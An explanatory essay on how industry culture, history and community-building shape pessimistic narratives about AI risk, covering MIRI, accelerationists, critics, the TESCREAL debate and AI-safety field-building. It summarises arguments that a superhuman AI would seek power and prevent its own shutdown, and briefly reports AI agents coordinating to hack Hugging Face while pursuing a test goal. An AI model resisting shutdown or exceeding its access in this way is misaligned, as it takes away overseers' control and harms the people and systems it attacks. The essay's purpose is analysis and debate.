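# How technology industry culture shapes pessimistic stories about AI risk

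## Who tells which story about advanced AI

Much of the public warning about artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the people who build it. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the rival AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, have both estimated the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity, and both companies continue to build more powerful systems. Others in the industry, many of them investors, expect AI to bring abundance and think the damage will come from fear of it. A third group, mostly academics and journalists, believes that the other two overrate the technology, or that talk about the future distracts from what AI does to people now.

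In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Outsiders give conflicting explanations of such warnings. The technology critic Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, treats them as promotion that wins press coverage and impresses investors. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, allows that the risk may be real but says the warnings still sell the product, because a technology that could end civilisation sounds capable of handling office email. The economics writer Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, thinks they are terrible marketing, like offering a microwave oven that will paralyse its owner and might destroy the species.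 Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* also considers them bad for business, because they invite hearings and pauses just when the companies need growth to justify selling shares to the public.

eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) reports that investors who favour rapid development speak of a well-financed doomsday "cult" and accuse it of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. In *Is there a ‘10%’ chance AI kills us all*, the physician Prasad describes the message as both advertising and an attack on competitors, but he has no doubt that the speakers mean it. He compares them to eminent medical researchers who sincerely promised cures that did not arrive. Marx and Smith disagree about whether fear helps to sell AI, which evidence could in principle settle. Sincerity is harder to judge, because an executive can both hold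 a belief and profit from it.

### Four stories

A risk narrative is a story that links today's AI to a future outcome, with causes, culprits and a remedy. Four such narratives dominate the debate about advanced AI.

The first story ends with humans losing control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, tells the starkest version. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), MIRI's Aaron Scher says the field wants to build AI "far smarter than all humans and we don't know how to do that safely". MIRI argues roughly that companies train their systems to pursue goals because goal-directed systems are useful and earn money, but nobody can yet make sure that those goals fit human welfare. On this argument, a system more capable than people and pursuing some other goal would probably seek resources and try to keep anyone from stopping it, since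 both would help it reach that goal. People would die as obstacles or as a side effect. Because humans would get no second attempt once a system had taken control, MIRI wants governments to agree on an "off switch" and halt development. It blames the laboratories and researchers who, in its view, do not treat the problem seriously. This is the core case of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future.

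The second story is about work. Its San Francisco catchphrase is the "permanent underclass", the people who will lose all economic leverage once AI does most jobs. City Journal's *The Permanent Underclass Is Already Here* recounts that the phrase began as something of an in-joke, with a meme that told readers how many months they had left to escape. Executives then took up the idea. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI could push people of lower cognitive ability into an unemployed or very badly paid underclass. A few weeks later Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted that machines would fully automate most professional computer work within a year. Altman has since backed away, saying of a jobs apocalypse that "my intuitions were just off". By May 2026 the two leading laboratories were contradicting each other in public, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other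 on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports. That spring's labour statistics did not settle the dispute. Axios cites Stanford researchers who found that unemployment since 2023 had risen mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI.

In the third story, the outcome is good and the culprits are the people who would slow AI development. Accelerationists believe that faster AI development is good and that slowing it does harm. Their online movement is called "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), and the best-known statement of their outlook is the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* argues that intelligence and energy increase each other and drive growth, that markets spread the gains, and that more technology can solve any material problem. It presents regulators and sceptics as obstacles, and its remedy is to build without their involvement.

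Critics of both camps tell the fourth story, which contains two claims that people often conflate. One is that AI is much less capable than either camp says. The other is that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from surveillance, biased decisions, exploited labour and the growing power of a few companies. A person can accept the second without the first. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) draw on both in an academic critique. They searched two scholarly databases for papers on AI and existential risk, found 233, and closely read the 81 that remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria. They report bold claims with thin support and little interest in infrastructure, politics or corporate power. They also ask whether extinction is one of what another writer called "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have compared with the real ones.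 Their criticism may well be fair to those 81 papers, but they included only peer-reviewed work. As they note, blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so their sample leaves out much of the case they are judging. They ran the search in September 2024, so the papers also predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, in pursuit of a testing goal, coordinated to hack the AI platform Hugging Face.

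The critics are also pessimistic, but about harm that doesn't depend on future machines. Merchant (2026) argues in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* that AI is mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them, and blames employers and technology companies.

### Groups that overlap

The loss-of-control story is told mainly by the AI safety community, a network of researchers, funders, forums and training programmes that work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of its members come from two groups, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalists, who gather around the forum LessWrong and are centred on Berkeley, worked out much of the case that AI could cause a catastrophe. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, provides staff and funding. Opponents call anyone in this area a "doomer",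 a mostly hostile label that also covers people outside these groups, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The abundance story is strongest in venture capital. eNCA names Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia as proponents. The academic critics include the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's effects on marginalised communities.

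The laboratories are harder to place. Amodei warns of extinction and of an underclass while selling AI. eNCA describes OpenAI as speaking of AI's dangers while still accelerating. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) criticizes industry manifestos for presenting AI as both a miracle and a terrorist's weapon. These claims are consistent, since anyone who thinks a technology is extremely powerful has reason to expect both great benefits and serious harms.

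The safety community also disagrees about the laboratories. Around the time of Anthropic's stock market debut in late 2026, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, MIRI's president Nate Soares and others signed a "MisAnthropic Statement", which accused the company of exploiting its reputation for safety to gain money and political influence. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* is hostile to everyone involved, but it describes a real split between people who want a careful company to win the race and people who want the race to stop.

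Individuals mix the stories as freely as companies do. Hunter Glenn lost his job as a copywriter soon after his employer adopted AI tools. At a protest outside Anthropic's offices, he told the Los Angeles Times that the threat to jobs was very real but that he worried more about the threat to civilisation (*They built AI*, 2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismisses an AI takeover, as the accelerationists do, but he sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, which is close to what the critics say. Zack Korman, a security expert, worried about AI doom in 2016 and later stopped, but he still supports work on AI safety (interviewed by the podcaster Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*). The journalist Sun (2026) writes in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* that most people she knows in the industry think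 the median person is "screwed". She found much the same expectation among doomers, accelerationists, leftists and libertarians.

Many in the industry quote a p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The catastrophe and the time span vary with the speaker, so the number doesn't necessarily sort people better than a label does. Smith reports that Altman once gave about 2% for human extinction and later said only that the risk was "big enough to take seriously". Amodei has repeatedly said 25%, sometimes for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction, so his figure can't be compared directly with Altman's.

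A person's p(doom) can depend on how they define doom. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who once identified with e/acc, gives a p(doom) of "literally zero" by 2050 but also a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by then. Someone with the same beliefs who counted that as doom would have to report at least 5%. Big Technology calls all such percentages guesswork. That seems right about their precision, but a person who says 25% still expresses a different view of the risk from one who says zero.

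*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that opinions about AI don't divide neatly into two camps. It starts with an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures. It also drew sharp criticism from researchers who wanted to limit AI's harms too, but thought the letter emphasised speculative risks over existing ones. Commentators saw the dispute as one between two tribes. In this stereotype, the "Ethics" tribe cares about present social harms and thinks AI is overhyped, while the "Alignment" tribe cares about extinction and treats it as a technical problem.

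Bristow and colleagues find one large substantive disagreement beneath this, over how likely uncontrollable AI is. That disagreement affects much else, including how urgent the matter looks and whether each side believes the other is arguing in good faith. They also find that the sides differ in values, with one counting the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, and the other putting the worst-off first. But both sides distrust the companies' sense of responsibility, worry about competitive pressure and support many of the same policies. Many people belong to neither side, including security professionals, open-source developers, libertarians and much of the world outside the rich countries. The worry is that once people sort themselves into camps, fewer can credibly tell their own side that the other has a point.

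### Stories as shared pictures of the future

A story matters more once institutions act on it. Scholars of science and technology call this kind of story a sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff defined the term in 2015 as a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions stabilise, that people perform in public, and that depends on advances in science and technology. Governments and funders who share such a vision direct money and rules towards it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) extends the idea to futures that people fear, and uses it to compare existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical scholars.

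They used discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts frame a subject. They chose one manifesto-like text for each group: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Andreessen's manifesto, and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022). They asked the same four sets of questions about each text, and their readings are as follows.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Extinction, unless states halt development | Abundance without limit | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
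| Social order and values | Survival first; all of humanity stands to lose | Markets and "builders" lead; critics obstruct | Shared authorship, fair pay for participants, a right to refuse |
| Science and technology | Progress that escapes human hands | The source of all lasting growth | Never neutral; not building is sometimes right |
| Room for human choice | A narrow window for global action | Free markets as the only road | Community resistance, or inequality hardens |

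Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding, shown in the last row, is that all three texts are deterministic. Each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy, and each treats the present as the decisive moment. They think this leaves too little room for ordinary, revisable policy, and they recommend rules that governments test and correct as evidence comes in.

"Deterministic" is a strong word for what Oldenburg and Papyshev found, since MIRI and DAIR both call for action that they think would change the outcome. The texts better support their narrower finding that each one offers a single turning point and one kind of rescue, with little about partial measures. The sample is also small. Oldenburg and Papyshev call it a snapshot and say that they cannot tell how such ideas reach policymakers. DAIR's text describes how the institute means to do research, so comparing it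 with a forecast of extinction takes some interpretation. None of the three texts comes from a leading AI laboratory, where people tell the hopeful and the fearful story together.

They also raise, but do not resolve, an objection to their preference for learning from experience. If MIRI is right that loss of control would be final, evidence of the worst failure would arrive too late to use. Whether loss of control would be final depends on facts about AI systems that cannot be learned from reading manifestos.

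Why people tell a story is therefore a separate question from whether it is true. Looking at who funds, hires and promotes the tellers, and at what they stand to gain, can help explain why they tell it, but checking whether it is true requires evidence about how AI systems behave, how well people can control them and what happens to jobs and wages. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) write in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that executives may back a slowdown for selfish reasons and that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. Big Technology notes that employees who speak out may get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, and that their warnings could still be correct. Likewise, an investor who would lose money under regulation may be right that a particular rule does harm, and a critic who has built a career on attacking the industry may be right that its machines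 are less capable than it claims.

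## Older ideas behind today's warnings

The fear that machines could displace the people who made them is more than 160 years old. It reached the founders of today's AI companies through novelists, mathematicians and mailing lists, and changed along the way. The influence is certain where a later author names an earlier one, but in other cases modern readers have noticed only a resemblance.

### From Butler to Good

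In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler applied the theory of evolution, which Charles Darwin had published four years earlier, to levers, pulleys and engines. He treated machines as a form of life that was developing much faster than animals and would one day rule over people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need humans to feed and repair them. His remedy, quoted in Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity*, was that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. He later reworked the letter for his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

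The novelist George Eliot took up the theme in a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, reprints the chapter. A character called Trost expects machines to free people from drudgery and always to need human care. The narrator, Theophrastus, is less sure, having watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the bad ones. He asks why machines, if they need less tending as they improve, should not eventually feed, repair and reproduce themselves. Natural selection would then "drive men altogether out of the field", after idleness had already weakened the human race. The machines would do everything better than people had, without feeling anything. Theophrastus then adds that nobody really believes this argument.

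Eliot's chapter combines the loss of work with the loss of control, two stories that people in the industry now tell about AI. But there is no sign that AI researchers got either story from her, so she is best seen as a precedent. The LessWrong user who posted about the chapter came across it while reading the book and was surprised by it.

Butler's influence is easier to show. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012), quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who referred to *Erewhon* in 1951 when he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) also names Butler, and complains that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed a machine could produce only what its makers had put in.

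Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought the machines of 1960 were much more hazardous than Butler's, which supplied only power and did no thinking. His main evidence was a checkers program that used the record of past games to adjust the weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

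One of the two dangers Wiener saw in such machines comes from their speed. A machine that acts faster than people can follow may do damage before they understand what it is doing, so an off switch is little help if they don't know to use it in time. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient falls over because the limbs send back no information about their position.

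The other danger comes from the goal the machine is given. Wiener expected the military to use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. The machines could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, a machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles that nobody will buy. He compared these cases to "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", tales in which magic grants people exactly what they ask for.

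This is close to what AI safety researchers now call the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a system goals that match what people want. Butler and Eliot had written about competition between species, but in Wiener's version a machine can do the harm without any rivalry, just by following its instructions.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, added the idea of self-improvement. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument does not establish how fast this would happen, and the process might be slow or stop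 early if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before. The mathematician John von Neumann had considered and rejected the idea of runaway AI in the 1940s, according to *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI.

Good combined hope and fear in a single argument. He opened his paper by asserting that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He later wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Others sometimes omit this condition when they repeat him. Gizmodo, for example, says that discussions of AI rarely leave out Good's argument, but it ends its quotation just before the word "provided".

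### From a mailing list to the laboratories

From the 1980s a few computer scientists and futurists, including Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, developed Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into the "technological singularity", a moment when technical progress becomes so fast that it transforms human life beyond recognition. The idea appealed to transhumanists, who want to use technology to lengthen human life and extend human abilities. The first organised transhumanists, who called themselves Extropians, debated on an internet mailing list.

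Two of the people who did most to shape current warnings, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, belonged to that circle, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, by the philosopher Émile Torres. Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong, and Bostrom became a philosopher at Oxford. A third Extropian, Ben Goertzel, popularized the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which roughly means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

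Yudkowsky and Bostrom began by hoping for superhuman AI. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, to bring it about sooner. He then came to think that it would be lethal unless its makers first learned to control its goals. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) describes the hopeful half of Yudkowsky's later position, that the machine will create a permanent utopia if researchers manage to align its goals with human ones on the first attempt.

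Bostrom introduced existential risk as a subject for study. Grba notes that Bostrom's 2002 essay *Existential Risks* used the term more broadly than most people do now. It covered extinction and any failure to reach technological maturity or spread beyond Earth. To estimate what humanity could lose, Bostrom calculated that the future could contain at least 10^58 people living in computer simulations. If they all count morally, cutting the chance of extinction by one part in a billion billion would save 10^40 lives on average, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Such calculations underlie longtermism, the view that our effect on the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics.

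Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience. Grba objects that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would come about, and that a program built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. The first objection was fair in 2014, when the route to such a system was guesswork. The second misses the argument, at least in MIRI's version, in which a system seeks power because power helps with almost any other goal.

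These ideas reached the companies partly through investors. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to start the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, was an early investor in DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010. In 2015 Elon Musk, who had warned that with AI "we are summoning the demon", started OpenAI with Sam Altman and other wealthy technologists, including the investor Peter Thiel. In 2021 several OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, left to found Anthropic. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, traces the race between all three companies to the same movement.

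Palladium goes further and says that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Altman, Musk and Amodei to create their laboratories. It gives no source, and Torres is a committed opponent of everyone involved. But Altman has confirmed part of the story. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few took the subject seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

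Good's paper contains a reason why a warning about AI might lead people to build it. If someone is going to build an ultraintelligent machine, and human survival depends on whether it is docile, then a person who trusts their own caution more than their rivals' has a motive to build it first. The founders surely had other motives, including curiosity and ambition, and Torres grants that Microsoft and Google are pursuing AI for profit. Tallinn's investment is evidence about his own fears, but little evidence about those of DeepMind's founders. It seems safe to say that fear of AI helped to start these companies, but not how much. Most newcomers now meet the ideas through courses, fellowships and jobs, long after the Extropian list lost its importance.

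### Apocalypse without God

Some scholars think these ideas come more from religion than from computer science. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, named one version "Apocalyptic AI". In Jewish and Christian apocalypses, God ends a corrupt world, creates a perfect one and raises the righteous in new bodies. Geraci found similar promises in the work of Moravec and Kurzweil, with evolution or technological progress in place of God.

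The anthropologist Beth Singler studied fear as well as hope. She attended a small conference of transhumanist-minded philosophy students at a British university, where one speaker hoped to use technology to abolish suffering and another session treated Earth as a place to leave behind. She also followed discussions on LessWrong, where she found people who expected machines to dominate humans. She connects both the hope and the fear to anxiety about the human condition. One conference and one forum can't show how common such attitudes are among people who build AI, but they do show that this kind of hope and dread develop close together.

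Torres describes transhumanism as a secular religion, invented by atheists who missed the purpose and hope that religion had offered. Torres also points to the phrase "God-like AI" and to Musk's description of AI as a demon. The choice Yudkowsky presents, between extermination and permanent utopia, looks very much like a last judgement.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. Wiener also used tales of magic and later wrote a book on machines and religion, *God and Golem, Inc.*, but the tales in his 1960 paper illustrate an argument that he has already made from checkers and feedback and that does not depend on them. The two kinds of story also differ in some respects. Landau-Taylor points out that Christian millenarians expected Christ to transform society, whereas people who fear technology expect it to destroy society. Believers in the AI catastrophe also expect to die in it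 with everybody else. And Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres, finds nothing sinister in atheists looking for meaning in improving this world, which they have done since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933.

Landau-Taylor gives a more recent origin, dating the popular belief that technology will end civilisation to the aftermath of the First World War. Victorian intellectuals had worried that industrial society would collapse when coal ran out, but the public was barely interested. After 1918, fear of such a collapse became widespread. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming.

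In each case, as Palladium tells it, experts describe an outcome that is possible in principle. Some of them then present it as likely within a decade or two, with looser arguments and many caveats, and popular writers leave out the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, even though no one has refuted the arguments. This account fits the early history better than an explanation based on a permanent religious need. Butler and Eliot could imagine human extinction, but no mass movement adopted the idea.

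The list is poor evidence against any particular warning, though. Nobody would be alive to record that a prediction of human extinction had come true, so every such prediction in the history books must be false or still open. Some of the dangers also shrank because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor credits the filters and waste treatment that rich countries made compulsory in the 1970s, and the replacement of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He accepts that each new prediction should be judged on its technical merits. His stronger complaint about AI concerns the quality of the arguments. He says the people making these predictions move from "possible" to "soon" by using elaborate models whose inputs are guesses.

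### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of a singularity), cosmism (the hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* states their thesis that much of the drive to build AGI rests on values from the British and American eugenics movement, and that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices persist in that drive.

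According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, they reached this conclusion by reading texts by leading figures, using investigative reporting to follow money between organisations, and drawing on histories of eugenics. They distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to control who had children. The second came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within a single generation. They connect the two through the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. An essay from the University of Fribourg makes the same connection through a 1962 London symposium where Huxley and other scientists discussed humanity's biological future.

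Some ugly evidence supports the claim that prejudice persists. Bostrom once wrote to the Extropian mailing list that black people are less intelligent than white people. When Torres found the email, Bostrom apologised for a slur in it but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim. Bostrom had also listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intellectually gifted people would have more children, slowly making humanity less clever.

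Brennan accepts an important part of the thesis. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Marc Andreessen wants it to go faster, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that our descendants should settle the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Newcomers to the AI debate can learn a lot from seeing such assumptions spelled out.

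Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Torres calls anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies a "TESCREAList". By that definition, an effective altruist who worries about AI and has read some LessWrong may qualify without wanting to live forever or leave Earth. Gebru and Torres partly allow for this. Globaia notes in a digest of their paper that their claim concerns the ideologies behind the race, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies.

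Another weakness of the eugenic lineage is that it leads, through Huxley, to the hope of creating superior beings rather than the fear of them. The argument that people could lose control of machines runs through Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good, and owes nothing obvious to Huxley. The two lineages are connected, since Butler and Galton both started from Darwin, but Butler dreaded the kind of superior successor that the eugenicists wanted to breed. Gebru and Torres may have explained something about why some people find superhuman intelligence attractive, but they have explained much less about why others find it frightening. A set of beliefs that Andreessen and Yudkowsky share also cannot explain why the two disagree.

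Torres attributes the fear to longtermism. To a longtermist, the worst part of an AI catastrophe would be the loss of trillions of future people, and the deaths of 8 billion living ones would be minor by comparison. Torres thinks this reasoning could excuse almost anything, and cites Yudkowsky's view that preventing AGI is worth the risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that the argument for worrying about AI doesn't depend on future people. Most people who worry about AI think a catastrophe could come within decades, and they put its probability far above one in a billion. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the expected loss is 800 million living people, and caring about them doesn't require longtermism.

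That reply seems right for anyone whose estimate is high, but it's less convincing as a general claim. Brennan also goes too far in saying that philosophy hardly enters into the dispute. Bristow and colleagues found that the two sides do differ over how much weight to give future generations against those who are worst off today, and the lower the estimate, the more that difference matters. Still, Brennan makes a point that is awkward for Torres, which is that Torres also favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so a person can evidently reject the entire bundle and still make much the same demand as MIRI.

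### Machines in the image of companies

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang proposed in 2017 that technologists who warned about AI were describing their own industry. The machine they feared pursues one goal without limit and ignores the damage. Chiang thought this idea came easily to them because they worked among companies that pursued growth and market share the same way. In his view, they were afraid of unrestrained capitalism but did not recognise it.

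The history only partly supports him. Wiener described the single-minded machine in 1960, before Silicon Valley had any such culture, and he drew it from folk tales and war games. But his bottle factory is a business that maximises output, which suggests that commerce was a natural model even then. Writers seem to imagine future machines in terms of what they already know. Butler and Eliot had Darwin in mind and imagined machines as competing species. Grba sees the same habit in Bostrom, and accuses him of assuming that any intelligent being will try to dominate because natural selection made humans that way.

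Chiang's comparison can also make the danger look more real. Companies are made up of people, many of whom have consciences, and must answer to courts and customers. If companies still do serious harm in pursuit of a narrow target, a more capable machine with fewer restraints might do worse. Still, the comparison gives good reason to ask why someone who fears a ruthless machine is so relaxed about ruthless firms. Grba makes a similar criticism of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns in *Human Compatible* (2019) about future systems that optimise for badly chosen objectives. Grba says Russell overlooks the flawed and harmful systems that organisations already use.

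### Can a fear this old rest on knowledge of AI?

The discovery of Eliot's chapter set off a long argument on LessWrong. Under the post *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a commenter called Matthew wrote that people who expect catastrophe often appeal to technical facts about deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. He argued that if a Victorian novelist could foresee the core of their concern, it can't depend deeply on those facts. He suggested that the concern might instead come from a feeling that artificial life is bad and biological life is good.

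One reply compared this to saying that the Wright brothers' confidence in their aeroplane couldn't rest on aerodynamics, because Leonardo da Vinci had also believed in flying machines. New evidence can support an old idea. Another commenter applied the same argument to optimists, noting that many Victorians presumably thought machines were tools and tools always obey, but this doesn't show that people who now give sophisticated reasons for optimism are secretly relying on the same thought.

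Matthew answered that he was talking about probability. Anyone could see in 1879 that machines might one day be dangerous, but many people now say that catastrophe is more likely than not, and he wanted to know what had moved them from the modest claim to the strong one. For example, if abstract reasoning supports a 5% chance of catastrophe and someone's estimate is 95% after seeing deep learning, then deep learning is the main source of their concern, whereas it contributed nothing if their estimate was already 95%.

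The shift in his example would require very strong evidence. The likelihood ratio measures that strength as how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1. To justify moving from 5% to 95%, the evidence from deep learning would have to be 361 times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. Moving from 5% to 50% takes a ratio of 19. Several of Matthew's opponents did not claim a ratio anywhere near 361. One of them put his own estimate below 50%, said that the older arguments justified something above 5%, and had found that his knowledge of modern machine learning barely changed his view overall.

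Another commenter pointed out that a person's estimate of catastrophe can rise sharply while their view of how dangerous AGI would be stays the same. The probability of catastrophe by some date is the probability that AGI arrives by then, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it does. Suppose someone thinks, on general grounds, that AGI would have a 60% chance of leading to catastrophe. If they think there is a 20% chance of AGI this century, their estimate of catastrophe is 12%. If fast progress convinces them that the chance of AGI is 90%, their estimate rises to 54%. Matthew replied that it had always been reasonable to expect AGI eventually, so its approach shouldn't make anyone gloomier. That is correct for a forecast with no end date made by someone who was already sure AGI would come, but most forecasts have an end date and most people were not sure.

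Matthew was largely right on the narrower question of what drives belief, and some of his critics agreed. One commenter searched Arbital, a website that sets out many of Yudkowsky's arguments, and found two results for "deep learning" and five pages of results for "utility function", a formal ranking of outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Most of Arbital's material predates large language models, so the count is weak evidence of what has persuaded people since. But it does show that the original case was about agents with goals, however those agents were built.

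Another participant observed that the same reasoning would apply to biological aliens who were cleverer than us and had evolved separately, so the case is not necessarily a prejudice against artificial life. On this account, deep learning alarms Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares because it may produce superhuman ability before anyone has a theory of how to give a machine human values. A person can reach that worry without knowing the details of the training process, just as, in a comparison from the same thread, someone in the path of a flood can judge where the water is going without knowing hydrodynamics.

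An argument of this sort still needs evidence from real machines. Wiener cited a checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer. He argued that a machine can learn, act faster than its operators and pursue the goal they specified instead of the one they meant, and he offered evidence that machines of his time had begun to show these features. Anyone who applies his argument to current systems has to offer similar evidence, and also has to show that the people running those systems would fail to notice and correct the problem. Butler and Eliot could not have supplied either kind of evidence.

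## How recruitment, funding and deference shape beliefs about AI risk

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), published in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues imagine a computer science student who cares about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds online forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future and how to do the most good in the world. The student decides to work on reducing the risks from AI, takes a job at a company that builds large language models, and spends free time reading safety papers on the same forums. Eventually the student notices that one community has guided most of these decisions, and that it increasingly influences companies, universities and governments too.

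A career in AI safety can include a fellowship and time in a shared office. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The people fellows meet there tend to live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Many work in the same few buildings, and their friends and partners often work at AI laboratories. Someone who ends up at Anthropic or OpenAI may therefore have learned the subject, made friends and earned a first salary among people who think AI could cause a catastrophe.

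Only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, but over a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. The guide attributes much of the growth to active recruitment and training. It also says that recruiters' dedication to the cause is critical, because committed people find it easier to inspire others. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, jokingly calls the logic behind this recruitment a pyramid scheme. Anyone who recruits two people like themselves has supposedly doubled their impact, but if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research.

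People also join because they like the community. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she used to meet people in effective altruism clothing who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. People often join churches and political parties for the same reason. Students further along this recruitment route may give higher estimates of AI risk because the arguments are good, because their friends believe them, or because students with low estimates dropped out early.

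### Four places where the community makes knowledge

Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They describe how this community works at four sites: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They think building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other at these sites.

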